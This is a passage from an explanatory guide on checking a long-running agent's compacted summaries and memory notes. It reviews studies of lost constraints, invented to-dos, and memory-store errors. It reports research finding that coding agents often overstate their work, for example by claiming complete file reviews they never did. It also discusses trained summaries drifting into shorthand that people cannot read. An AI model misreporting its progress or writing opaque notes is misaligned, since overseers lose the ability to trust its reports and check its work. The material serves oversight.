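Wang and colleagues also added a line to the summary prompt telling the model to preserve every lasting constraint. This helped, but fewer than 40% of the constraints survived in ordinary chats. A separate constraint extractor did much better. It is a small model that reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting instruction to a list outside the conversation. After each compaction, the program attaches the list to the summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the constraints. With it, the model chose the permitted action in 93% to 96% of the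 test questions, compared with about 54% without it, which is close to guessing because each question had two options.

If a firm has such an extractor, a successor would already have a list of rules, though perhaps not a complete one. The extractor skips instructions that apply only to the current task, and it reads only the user's messages, so a rule about Harlan that came from a supplier's email would not be on the list. If the firm has no extractor, the successor can apply the same method afterwards by running a model over the user's messages in the raw log.

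### Rules lost over a long job

CONPACT measures one compaction at a time, mostly with fairly small models. Salle and colleagues followed stronger models through many compactions. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, on three sets of long tasks. In one set, ProgramBench, the agent gets a program it can run but not read, and must write its own version that behaves the same way. The first message contains three rules: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must produce original work.

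OpenCode's summary prompt tells the model to keep constraints that should persist. Even so, an average of 0.92 of the three rules was missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. The models differed widely:

| Model | Rules missing from a summary, on average (of 3) | Summaries with none of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
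| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

Salle and colleagues think the losses rise because whatever one summary leaves out is also missing from the next. This is surely part of the reason, but the mix of models probably contributes too. At the lowest threshold in the study, GPT-5.3-Codex had about 28 compactions per run and Claude Opus 4.6 about five. The averages for late summaries must therefore come mostly from the GPT models, which lost more than one rule on average in their first summary.

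Little of this was visible in the task scores. More frequent compaction made no clear difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can recover its progress by reading its own files, while the rules exist only in the conversation. Likewise, a successor can tell from a half-finished program what the agent has built, but not what the user had forbidden. One method in the study saves the whole history to a file before each summary, which didn't improve the agents' scores but would help a successor.

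The evidence is less clear on how often a missing rule leads to a broken one. On ProgramBench, agents later broke a rule in 0.6% of cases where the summary lacked it and 0.3% of cases where the summary had it. There were only 26 violations in all, so the difference could be chance. Ten of the twelve Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule did so before the first compaction, so compaction can't have caused those violations. The inbox experiment shows a stronger effect, probably because the forbidden action was the obvious next step in the task. Many rules matter only occasionally. Nobody at the payments firm has a reason to email Harlan's accounts desk until the credit note is late, and by then the successor may be the one deciding.

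### Real coding sessions

Benchmarks have a fixed goal, but real users add instructions as they go, so Salle and colleagues studied 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between people and coding agents. They used a model to extract the 269 constraints still in force when a compaction happened and to check which ones were in the next summary. The summaries left out 19% of the constraints. A second model, which judged slightly more strictly, counted 24.5% as missing.

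The losses depended heavily on the kind of instruction:

- Feature requirements describe what to build, for example a warning that should appear under a certain condition. The summaries lost 6.2% of these.
- Process instructions cover how to go about the work, such as pausing for review between phases. The summaries lost 35.9%.
- Scope exclusions set out what the agent must not change or do. The summaries lost 36.8%.

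The two studies measured different kinds of constraints, which helps explain why retention was 17% in CONPACT and 81% here. More than a third of the SWE-chat constraints were feature requirements, which are part of the work itself and hard to leave out of a summary of it. CONPACT has only constraints on how the agent behaves, and most of them are unrelated to the surrounding conversation. This difference can't explain the whole gap, though, because even scope exclusions survived 63% of the time in SWE-chat.

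The models probably explain another large part of the difference. The SWE-chat sessions come from Claude Code, while most of CONPACT's summaries come from smaller open-weight models. When Wang and colleagues tested those models on 126 constraints that people had written in real software requests, none of their set-ups kept more than 28.6%, so coding work alone doesn't produce high retention.

CONPACT's main test also puts each constraint in the first user message, where it is most likely to be dropped, while SWE-chat users could state theirs at any time. The judge in CONPACT counted a constraint only if the summary stated it as an instruction, whereas in SWE-chat a clear implication was enough. Nobody has tested the same constraints with both procedures, so how much each difference contributes is unknown.

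Both studies found that instructions about how to work were poorly retained, which may be the most useful result for a successor. In CONPACT, these instructions had the lowest retention of the five types tested. A detailed description of the product is weak evidence that the summary includes all the rules.

### Summaries of summaries

A job that lasts for months will go through many compactions. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, measured the effect of three in a row. They placed 20 constraints in a simulated project conversation of 88 turns. Each constraint departed from common practice, for example a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three. After one compaction, 91% of the constraints remained, falling to 62% after two and 46% after three.

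If every round had lost 9%, as the first did, 75% would have been left after three. The later rounds did more damage, but they also left a shorter text, which was 9 times shorter than the original after the first round and 31 times shorter after the third. Zahn and Chana propose a memory system that stores facts outside the prompt, so they have an interest in showing that compaction works badly. The conversation was also artificial. Their result still fits the pattern on ProgramBench.

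They also found that the model reported missing facts but not missing rules. In another test, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compress 2,000 facts about drugs into a summary about 37 times shorter. The model then answered 40% of questions about particular facts correctly. For the other 60%, it said it didn't have the information, and it made nothing up. When a rule was lost, the model kept working and broke it with no sign of doubt, because nothing in the task prompted it to check whether a rule existed. An agent that has lost an unusual rule follows common practice instead, so its work looks normal. For example, a successor who sees three retries in the code has no reason to suspect that the user wanted seven.

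Memory notes can decay in the same way if an agent keeps rewriting them. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) calls the gradual loss of detail through repeated rewriting "context collapse", and the tendency to drop specialist knowledge in favour of short summaries "brevity bias". It proposes adding and revising separate entries instead of rewriting the whole text. A successor therefore has reason to prefer a long, untidy list of dated notes to a polished page that the model has rewritten many times.

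### A worked case with forty instructions

Suppose the user of the payments agent has given it 40 instructions over the months. Twenty describe what it should produce, such as a weekly list of open invoices. Ten are about how to work, for example to show the finance director any payment over 10,000 euros before sending it. Ten set limits, such as not touching payroll. If each kind of instruction disappears as often as in the SWE-chat sessions, one compaction would have this effect:

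| Kind of instruction | Number given | Share lost | Expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature requirements | 20 | 6.2% | 1.2 |
| Process instructions | 10 | 35.9% | 3.6 |
| Scope exclusions | 10 | 36.8% | 3.7 |
| Total | 40 | | 8.5 |

The successor should expect eight or nine instructions to be missing, and about seven of those to be process instructions or scope exclusions. The summary would still describe nearly everything the agent is supposed to produce, so it could easily look complete.

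If the same rates applied to each of three compactions, about 18 of the 40 would be gone, including roughly 15 of the 20 on methods and limits. This is a rough projection. An instruction that survives one summary may be more likely to survive the next, which would make the losses smaller, but Zahn and Chana's later rounds suggest they could be larger. Payments also differ from coding, and none of these studies covers a job that lasted months.

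### What to look for first outside the summary

The user's messages in the raw log are the best place to start, beginning with the first one. It often contains the task and the basic rules, and rules stated there are the most likely to be missing from the summary. In CONPACT's conversations with tools, users wrote only about 9 of 120 turns on average, so a person could read everything the user wrote and skip the tool results.

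If there are too many messages to read, the successor can search them for words that often mark a rule. Wang and colleagues searched software requests for constraints this way, using terms like "don't", "never", "must not", "unless", "only if" and "leave as is". Simple negations, such as "don't" and "never", matched 89 of the 126 constraints they found. The search returned 1,610 paragraphs to check, so most hits were false. It will also miss some rules, such as "Run it past Maria first", which contains none of these terms. Their figures don't measure how many, because they looked for constraints only in the paragraphs the search returned. For a payments agent, it would make sense to add "until", "before", "approve" and "wait", along with the names of suppliers.

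The successor should next look at rules that were never summarized, such as those in the system prompt, in instruction files and in the extractor's list, if there is one. If the program has saved earlier summaries, the oldest is worth comparing with the newest. A rule missing from the newest may have expired, or the model may have dropped it. The log from the time between the two summaries should show which happened.

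Bank records and sent mail are still better sources for payments and promises than any summary. The reasons for past decisions are harder to find. None of these experiments measured how well summaries preserve those reasons, so the successor should look for them in the messages around each decision.

The order of this search depends on what the successor has to do soonest. Before paying or emailing a supplier, which they can't undo, they should look for any rule about that supplier and that kind of action. If the log is gone, they can ask the people who gave the agent its instructions what it was not allowed to do.

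## Checking the agent's notes for things that never happened

An agent's notes can also contain things that never happened, such as a to-do nobody asked for or a payment that didn't go through. A successor is more likely to catch these than to notice a missing rule, because they can look for each line's source in the raw log.

### Why summaries contain inferences

Most compaction prompts ask for more than a record of events. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) collects 29 of them from the official code or documentation of widely used agent systems, and 21 of these ask the model for decisions or next steps. Google's Gemini CLI, for example, asks for the current plan and the immediate next step. The model has to work out what should happen next, and it writes its conclusions in the same style as the facts it got from tools. In a summary for the payments agent, "invoice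 4471 is unpaid" might come from the accounting system, while "ask Harlan for a delivery date" might be the model's own idea.

To measure how much of a summary has no outside source, Min and Chen ran an agent on 90 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for things like messages, music and payments. The agent attempted each task three times. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was the agent's model and also wrote the summaries, using OpenClaw's prompt. The 667 summaries contained 26,881 entries:

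| Section of the summary | Entries | Share without a source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9% |

Jev, a model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability, labelled each entry. It estimated the probability that some of the entry's content came from a tool result or from the previous summary. Entries that scored below 0.5 counted as having no source.

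Jev's shares of entries without a source are upper bounds, because it often missed a source that was there. Min and Chen tested it on 300 entries, half of them decisions and half to-dos, which language models had labelled from written instructions. Jev recognised only 64.2% of the entries that had a source. The published percentages imply that about 18% of the sample had no source, whereas Jev's shares for the decisions and to-dos sections average 44%.

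The figure for pending user requests needs even more caution. Min and Chen didn't count the user's own request as a source, because it stays in the prompt after compaction. But OpenClaw puts that request first in the summary's list of pending requests, which has only about two entries. So roughly half of the entries are probably the real task, and the model can't have invented 86.1% of them.

Decisions and to-dos with no source usually disappear at the next compaction, and the model writes new ones. Only 20.5% were still there one summary later, yet each summary had about four unsourced ones. Entries with a source disappeared almost as fast, so a successor can't identify an invented to-do by checking whether it lasts.

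### Failures that began with a summary entry

The agent failed in 44 runs. Min and Chen set aside 9 of these because the task's reference solution was faulty. In 29 of the other 35, the agent failed by acting on a specific summary entry. Tool results supported 4 of the 29 entries, contradicted 3 and gave no support for the other 22.

The most common fault, in 15 runs, was that the summary changed the meaning of an instruction by rewording it. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary changed this to sending the friend the film list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. In five runs, the summary added something for the agent to deliver. When one user wanted a refund, the summary added "verify and report the resulting transaction", and the agent submitted a transaction number that the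 task didn't call for. In three runs, the summary misstated a fact, such as the amount one roommate had received.

Most unsourced entries did no such damage, since nearly every summary had a few and the agent still succeeded in most of its 270 runs. The 35 failures aren't independent, because nine came from variants of a single task. If each type of fault is counted only once per group of similar tasks, 15 of 19 cases followed an entry. Language models traced the failures, though two separate rounds agreed in every run on whether the failing action followed an entry. The analysis covers only one summary prompt in one simulated environment, where compaction began at about 4,000 tokens, far earlier than in ordinary use.

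### Removing entries without a source

Min and Chen propose a remedy called Source-Judged Compaction. After each compaction:

1. The program splits the new summary into entries.
2. For each entry, it searches the tool results for passages with matching words.
3. Jev receives all the entries, these passages and the previous summary, and estimates for each entry whether any of it came from a source.
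4. The program deletes every entry that scores below 0.5 and leaves the rest as they were.

They tested it on AppWorld and on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks, with two models. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts:

| Test and model | Full history | Ordinary summaries | After removing entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
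| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% |

The gains are largest where ordinary summaries did the most harm. Jev costs less than a fifth of a cent per task.

However, the method can drop plans that a human reader would want to know about. It kept over 90% of exact identifiers but only 28.5% to 64.9% of open to-dos. A plan with no outside source may still be what the agent meant to do. If the payments agent had decided to pay Harlan in the next weekly run, a successor would want to know, even though no tool result or user message mentions it. The agent can make a new plan from the instruction in its prompt, but the successor can't recover the old one from a summary that omits it.

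The deleted entries were also about as accurate as the others. In the sample of 300, 90.6% of entries without a source were correct, compared with 92.2% of those with one. Only 24 entries were wrong, too few to rule out a moderate difference, but the result gives no reason to assume that an entry is false because it has no source. In one AppWorld task, the method deleted a correct note about who should receive a text message, and MiniMax-M3 then failed in two of three attempts.

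Both tests used a single user instruction that stayed in the prompt. In a job with months of messages, many of the user's requests would be only in the history. Min and Chen say the method would have to count those requests as sources, which they haven't tried. If a firm uses a filter like this, the successor should ask whether the program kept the summaries from before the deletions. Labeling entries is safer than deleting them.

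### Errors in long-term memory stores

Memory stores that build up over many sessions have similar faults. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested several memory products on simulated conversations with 20 invented users, averaging about 160,000 tokens per user. The researchers knew which facts each session should add or change, so they could separately check how well the products extracted facts, updated old ones and answered questions. They used GPT-4o to score the results.

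| System | Accuracy of stored entries | Updates made correctly | Updates made wrongly | Updates not made | Questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 60.9% | 25.5% | 0.5% | 74.0% | 19.2% |
| Memobase | 32.3% | 5.2% | 0.6% | 94.3% | 30.0% |
| MemOS | 59.6% | 62.1% | 0.4% | 37.5% | 15.2% |
| Supermemory | 60.8% | 16.4% | 1.2% | 82.5% | 22.2% |
| Zep | not measured | 47.3% | 0.4% | 52.3% | 21.9% |

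The low accuracy comes mostly from entries that matched no fact Mem0 should have stored. About two thirds of the entries did match one, and these scored 86% for accuracy. By subtraction, the other third scored only about 14%.

False entries can come from what the assistant says. The researchers had the assistant mention false details that the user neither confirmed nor denied. In one example, a user has friends called Linda and Joseph, the assistant calls them Linda and Mark, and the system stores Mark. Mem0 ignored 57% of such details and MemOS 45%, so many were stored as facts about the user. When the researchers added irrelevant chats to bring each history to a million tokens, MemOS ignored only 29%. The payments agent could make the same mistake by storing its own guess about why Harlan is late as something Harlan said. A successor should check both whether anyone said what a note records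 and who said it.

Chen and colleagues warn that the low rate of wrong updates, about 1% or less, is misleading because the systems attempted so few updates. Nearly one in ten of the updates Memobase made was wrong. The more common problem is an old fact that the system never changed. Such an entry has a genuine source in the log, but a later message contradicts it, so the successor has to trace the entry to its source and then search the later messages for changes.

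These conversations are about people's personal lives rather than their work, and Mem0 was tested before it stopped overwriting entries. Several of the researchers also helped develop MemOS, which did best on most measures.

*EvalMem* (2026) reports much lower figures for false entries. It tested seven memory systems on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. On average, wrong stored values contributed to wrong answers on 1.3% of all questions, entries without any basis on 0.8%, and retrieval faults on 22.1%. The two results don't conflict, because *EvalMem* counts a false entry only if it bears on a question the system got wrong, while *HaluMem* checks everything in the store. An agent may never have used most of its false entries, but a successor who exports and reads the whole store will see them all.

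Finding out how a false entry got into an agent's notes is hard even with special tools. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) added code to four memory systems to record every operation and the data it used. They asked models to find the first operation responsible for each of 160 failures, and the best method identified it in 46% of cases. A successor usually won't have such detailed records, so they should focus on whether an entry is true rather than how it went wrong.

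### Agents' reports of finished work

A successor most needs to trust what the notes say about progress, but agents often overstate how much they have done. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from SWE-chat, the collection of real coding sessions, with the conversation and tool records before each one. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.2%). They counted a claim as unfaithful only if it contradicted the records or went beyond what the records established. The agent's failure to test a claim was not enough by itself.

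Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then withdrawn. Overstated success accounted for 69.3% of these, although users may notice it more often than other errors. Many reports described real work but claimed more than it showed. One agent combined two versions of a program, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the request was still open. Another reported that a fix was running and healthy, but the health check it relied on was for the previous version. In both cases, a successor who looked only for a successful test or check in the log would have found one.

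Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested a claim that is easier to verify. They gave agents built on twelve models a folder of files to review, such as the code of a payments service, and asked them to report what they had covered. All the files would have fit in the context window. The researchers counted a file as opened if a tool result contained at least one line found only in that file.

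In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file. Of these incomplete reviews:

- 52.8% claimed to be complete
- 27.5% didn't mention the gap
- 19.6% admitted it

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed deliberately planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything.

The first two groups make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, or 54.6% of all runs. The share of all runs is the fairer comparison with the 37.2% from real sessions. It is probably higher than 37.2% because the tasks centred on reading every file, which agents often fail to do.

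Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the records of what they did. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine were claims of completion. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the records, though with so few cases the true error rate could still be above 10%. If time is short, a successor should still check "paid" before "not yet paid", unless acting on a wrong "not yet paid" would send the money twice.

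### Tracing entries to the log

A successor who has the raw log can check the notes in five steps.

1. Split the text into single claims. The Harlan entry, for example, contains several.
2. Sort the claims by kind, because this determines where to look. Identifiers, amounts and events should appear in tool results, instructions in messages from people, and promises in sent mail. Plans and explanations may appear only in the agent's own messages.
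3. Search the log for each claim, first for exact strings such as "4471", then for other wording and for the dates around it.
4. Read the original message or tool result rather than the agent's comment on it, and check that it concerns the same invoice, date and conditions. Then look for later messages that changed it.
5. Mark the claim as *observed* if a tool result or a person's message states it, *inferred* if the agent concluded or planned it during the work, and *untraceable* if neither is in the log. If the log contradicts the claim, correct it and note the line that does so.

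One failed search isn't enough to mark a claim as untraceable. When *EvalMem* searched for facts known to be in a memory store, using only the test question as its query, it missed 29.8% of them. After it added the original evidence to the query and ran several kinds of search, it missed 4.4%. A successor doesn't have the original evidence, but they can search for the supplier's name, the amount and the date separately. If an entry cites its source, they should also look beyond the citation, because *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) notes that a valid memory can have incomplete references. That paper's checks search the wider history from before the agent wrote the entry.

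Earlier summaries and notes don't count as sources. An invented to-do that appears in six summaries may have been copied five times. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) likewise says that an agent's repeated observations are not independent votes. A false claim's absence from the newest summary also doesn't mean that the agent corrected it. *KEEPER* (2026) distinguishes between errors that persist from one update to the next and errors that come back after a correct statement.

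A language model can do a first pass. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the records behind them. When they just asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 59.7% of the ones human annotators had marked. When they gave it a procedure for checking each type of error in turn, it caught 87.0%, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. The successor would still have to find the claims it missed, about one in eight.

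### The invoice example

Suppose the payments agent compacted its history on 5 May. The new summary has five lines about Harlan, and it has lost the ban on emailing the accounts desk. The successor traces each line:

| Line in the summary | Kind | What the log contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold invoice 4471 until the credit note for 1,860 euros arrives | Instruction | A message from the finance director on 14 April | Observed |
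| The credit note has not arrived | Event | A mailbox search on 4 May with no results | Observed, as of 4 May |
| Pay Harlan within five days of receiving the credit note | Commitment | An email to Harlan's sales manager promising payment within five days of Harlan sending it | Observed, but needs correcting |
| Check the mailbox every morning | Plan | A message in which the agent decided to do this, then daily searches | Inferred |
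| Email Harlan's accounts desk on Friday to ask for the credit note | To-do | No request and no earlier plan | Untraceable |

Source-Judged Compaction would probably have deleted the last two lines, since neither began with a tool result. The successor should treat the two lines differently from each other. The morning check was the agent's real routine, and if nobody continues it, the credit note could go unread until the five days have passed. The Friday email first appears in the summary. It looks like an ordinary next step, but following it would break the finance director's rule.

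The successor can avoid the mistake without already knowing that rule, because the director's message of 14 April, which they open to check the first line, also contains the ban. Even without the ban, a to-do that can't be traced to a source and involves contacting a supplier or moving money should wait until someone at the firm confirms it.

OpenClaw's summaries in AppWorld had about 40 entries each. At three minutes per entry, tracing a summary that long would take two hours. If the successor has less time, they should start with the entries they are about to act on. An "observed" mark covers only what the log recorded, so they still have to check payments against the bank statement.

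## Summaries trained to help the model

Most compaction summaries come from a model following a prompt. Some developers also train the model on its own summaries, using reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens from better attempts more likely. If an attempt includes a compaction, those tokens can include the summary. The score usually depends on whether the agent finished the task, so an attempt with a summary that no person could follow can score just as high if the model works well from it.

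### Scoring a summary by the final result

In *MemAgent*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about texts far longer than their context window. The model reads 5,000 tokens at a time, and after each part it replaces its memory with a new one of up to 1,024 tokens. When it answers, it sees only the question and the last memory. A program scores the answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.

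The model makes 16 attempts at each question, and the algorithm subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward. If 4 of the 16 are correct, the average is 0.25, so a correct attempt scores +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. Every memory in an attempt gets the same score, whether or not it contributed to the answer. With this training, the larger of the two models answered 80.5% of questions correctly on texts of about 7,000 tokens and 71.1% on texts of 3.5 million tokens, which take about 700 rewrites of the memory. Without the training, accuracy dropped substantially as the texts got longer.

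Suppose the payments firm trained its agent this way and rewarded it for paying the right invoices. Training would reinforce a note that wrongly explained Harlan's delay whenever the payment was still correct, and it would penalize an accurate note if the agent later made an unrelated mistake. Over thousands of attempts, much of this noise would average out for notes that affect payments. But the reason for the ban on emailing the accounts desk might never affect a payment, so training would not reward the model for using part of its 1,024 tokens to record it.

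Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, rewards summaries in a similar way when it trains its coding model, Composer. Cassano and Rush described the method in *Training Composer for longer horizons* in March 2026. Composer writes its own compaction summaries and gets space to think before each one. The final reward applies to every token Composer produced, including the summaries. Cassano and Rush don't mention a reward for readability.

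Cursor's trained summaries average about 1,000 tokens, and the prompt for them contains little more than "Please summarize the conversation". Cursor compared them with an untrained method that uses a prompt of thousands of tokens and produces summaries averaging over 5,000. On Cursor's own benchmark, the trained summaries halved the errors that compaction caused. This kind of training is already used in a commercial product. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists self-summarization as part of the model's reinforcement learning, and Composer 2.5 is trained the same way, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

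*ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses two models for web research. One learned to write summaries by imitating more than 9,000 examples from a larger model. The other, the agent, searches the web and continues from the summaries. Reinforcement learning changes only the agent, which gets a reward of 1 if a third model judges its final answer correct. The wording of the summaries therefore comes from imitation, and the reward can affect them only through what the agent looks up. On a set of hard Chinese-language search questions, the smallest agent scored 8.2% without summaries, 13.7% with them, and 20.5% after reinforcement learning.

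### RECAP's reward for unchanged behaviour

A single score at the end of a long task says little about any one summary, because so much else affects the result. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, therefore add a second reward. It is based on the idea that a good summary lets the model act as it would have with the full history. In simplified form:

reward = *R* − λ · *D*(*m*)

*D*(*m*) = Σⱼ KL( π(· | *c*, *s*ⱼ) ‖ π(· | *h*, *s*ⱼ) )

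- *R* is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't.
- *m* is the summary, and *D*(*m*) is its distortion, the amount by which it changes the model's later behaviour.
- *h* is the full history before compaction.
- *c* is the compressed context, made up of the task instructions, the summary and the agent's most recent step.
- *s*ⱼ is everything that has happened between the compaction and token *j*.
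- π(· | *c*, *s*ⱼ) is the list of probabilities the model gives to each possible next token when it sees *c* and *s*ⱼ. With *h* in place of *c*, it is the same list for a model that still has the full history.
- KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the first list is from the second. It is 0 when they are identical.
- λ sets how much the distortion counts. Jiang and colleagues chose 0.1 for web research and 0.03 for programming.

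The sum covers the tokens of the agent's actions up to the next compaction or the end of the task. In theory, *D* is an average over all the ways the agent might continue, but RECAP estimates it from the one continuation the agent produced.

For two lists of probabilities *p* and *q*, the divergence is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over all possible tokens. Suppose the payments agent's next token must be either "hold" or "pay", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 when it has the full history. If a summary leads to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.04. If another summary omits the hold and leads to 0.2 and 0.8, it is about 1.36. The second summary gets a much larger penalty at the token where the omission matters, even if the agent later notices its mistake and completes the task.

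This reward should do more to preserve rules than a reward for the result alone, but only rules that affect the agent's work before the next compaction. If the agent has no reason to email Harlan before then, leaving the ban out of the summary barely lowers the reward. Jiang and colleagues confirm that distortion after a later compaction provides no training signal for earlier summaries. The reward also uses the model with the full history as the standard, so if that model misinterprets an instruction, a summary that preserves the mistake scores well.

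RECAP also trains the model to act after each compaction as it would have with the full history. With both additions, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 62.8% on web research, compared with 58.2% when the task result was the only reward. On programming, it scored 51.1%, compared with 46.8%. The web research gain is less certain because that score had a standard deviation of 3.9 points over four evaluation runs.

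### Samples of trained memories

Yu and colleagues print several of their model's memories. One is from a question about where in New York the director of the film *Big Stone Gap* is based. It includes "Adriana Trigiani, who is based in Greenwich Village, New York City" and a note about a Swedish songwriting team in New York, which the model saved early on as potentially useful.

Another memory is just as easy to read but false. The model was asked where the former employer of the singer Sachin Warrier has its headquarters. The employer is Tata Consultancy Services, in Mumbai. When the model reached that fact, its memory was already full of notes on unrelated companies, and the new note broke off before naming the city. The memory still contained a line about an unnamed company in Faridabad, which the model later attached to Tata, writing "the headquarters of Tata Consultancy Services is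 in Faridabad, Haryana, India". Yu and colleagues could trace the error because they had kept every version of the memory. A successor with only the last version would at least find a warning, because another line still listed the headquarters of Warrier's company as unknown.

A person can sometimes get more from a memory than the model did. In one case, the model was asked for the population of the "country" that contains a lake in Brown County, Kansas. The expected answer was the county's population, 9,984. The model gave the population of the United States, although its memory contained both figures. The memory received no reward, but a person who noticed the ambiguity could have found the expected answer in it.

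A summary in *ReSum* describes a study of how high fleas jump. It gives 15.5 cm for the cat flea and correctly lists the dog flea's figure as missing. The agent's next search showed that 15.5 cm was the dog flea's figure and that the cat flea's was 13.2 cm. A person who trusted the summary and looked up only the missing number would have ended up with 15.5 cm for both.

The longest sample comes from Composer, which had to make the game Doom run on a simulated processor. Its summary reduces more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000, under headings such as what it has built, what is still broken and where the files are. The summary explains that the build must keep its symbol table because the simulator uses the table to find the start of the program. It also reports that no image has appeared yet and lists what to try next.

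The agent had to turn off PIC (position-independent code, a compiler option). The compiler settings and the full line about PIC show this, but the line begins "PIC was required to avoid", so a hurried reader could think the program needs it. According to the summary, the agent also rewrote part of the simulator, a file the user had supplied. A successor couldn't tell from the summary whether the user had agreed to that, and would need to ask.

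| Sample | Readable | Complete enough to act on | Faithful | Usable without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent, film director | Yes | Yes, for its one question | Yes | Yes |
| MemAgent, Tata | Yes | No, the right city is gone | No | Yes |
| ReSum, fleas | Yes | No, but it admits the gap | One figure has the wrong species | Yes |
| Composer, Doom | Yes, for a programmer | Mostly | Needs checking against the log and files | Yes, with the files it mentions |

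In all four, the wording is ordinary and the faults are in the content. This is weak evidence about trained summaries in general because the researchers chose what to print and Cursor also sells Composer. Jiang and colleagues print no summaries.

### Reasons to expect readable text

A model already writes human language when this training starts, and it has to read its summary back as ordinary text in a prompt. To develop a private code, it would have to learn both to write the code and to understand it, and an attempt would probably fail if it had learned only one. The training is also fairly short. RECAP uses 150 steps, and the first and longer stage of MemAgent's training takes about 400.

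MemAgent's training also penalizes the model for drifting from the original. The training formula subtracts 0.001 times the divergence between the trained model's token probabilities and the original's. Since the original writes plain English, this should pull the memories towards plain English, though the penalty is too small to guarantee it.

Yu and colleagues also had their trained models summarize government reports and meeting transcripts, then measured the share of words in reference summaries that also appeared in the models' summaries. The larger model's summaries contained 37.2% of the words for the reports and 50.2% for the meetings, compared with 31.2% and 47.5% for the original model without the memory method. A model that had drifted into a private vocabulary would probably have done worse. However, the test covers finished summaries, not the working memory, and a longer summary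 can score higher just by containing more words.

In *ReSum*, the same trained summarizer helped search agents of three sizes and a separate research agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, so its summaries don't depend on a code that only one model understands. But that summarizer learned by imitation. In MemAgent, Composer and RECAP, the same model writes and reads the memory, so the two skills can develop together.

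### Reasons to expect drift

A reward for finished tasks doesn't favour plain wording over shorthand, and limited space favours shorthand. RECAP also uses no penalty for drifting from the original model. The payments agent might learn to write "4471 HL hold/CN 1860, no AP mail", which a person with the firm's records could probably work out. It would be worse if an ordinary word gradually took on a special use, because the note wouldn't look as if it needed decoding. For example, the agent might learn to write "waiting" for any supplier it must not contact. This could work just as well for the agent, but a person would read it as a description of the payment and might send a reminder.

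Jiang and colleagues tested RECAP's two additions separately, and the results show how the length of summaries can change once their reader is trained too. The lengths are averages per summary, presumably in tokens:

| Added to the task reward | Web research: accuracy | Web research: length | Programming: accuracy | Programming: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.2% | 1,146 | 46.8% | 966 |
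| Reward for low distortion | 56.7% | 1,788 | 47.9% | 917 |
| Training of later actions | 60.3% | 468 | 47.1% | 557 |
| Both | 62.8% | 709 | 51.1% | 1,003 |

When the researchers trained only the later actions, the summaries shrank by 59% and 42% while accuracy rose slightly. The agent also made fewer tool calls, so it probably wasn't compensating by looking everything up again. It may have dropped useless detail, or it may have learned to do more with vaguer notes, which a person couldn't do. The lengths alone don't show which happened. With both additions, the programming summaries were about as long as before, so the training doesn't always shorten them.

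Clearer evidence of drift comes from reasoning text, which a model writes before it answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model R1-Zero wrote reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and formatting. For its next model, R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language, and reported that this slightly lowered performance. A developer could presumably add a similar reward for summaries, although it is much easier to measure whether a summary keeps to one language than whether it makes sense to a successor.

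This result is about reasoning text and may not carry over to memory. While a model reasons, the original question is still in its context, so a garbled step does little harm if the model can look at the question again. After a compaction, the summary has to state whatever the model needs from the history, which gives the model a stronger incentive to be explicit. On the other hand, a memory often has a tighter length limit than reasoning, and the model may reread it hundreds of times during training.

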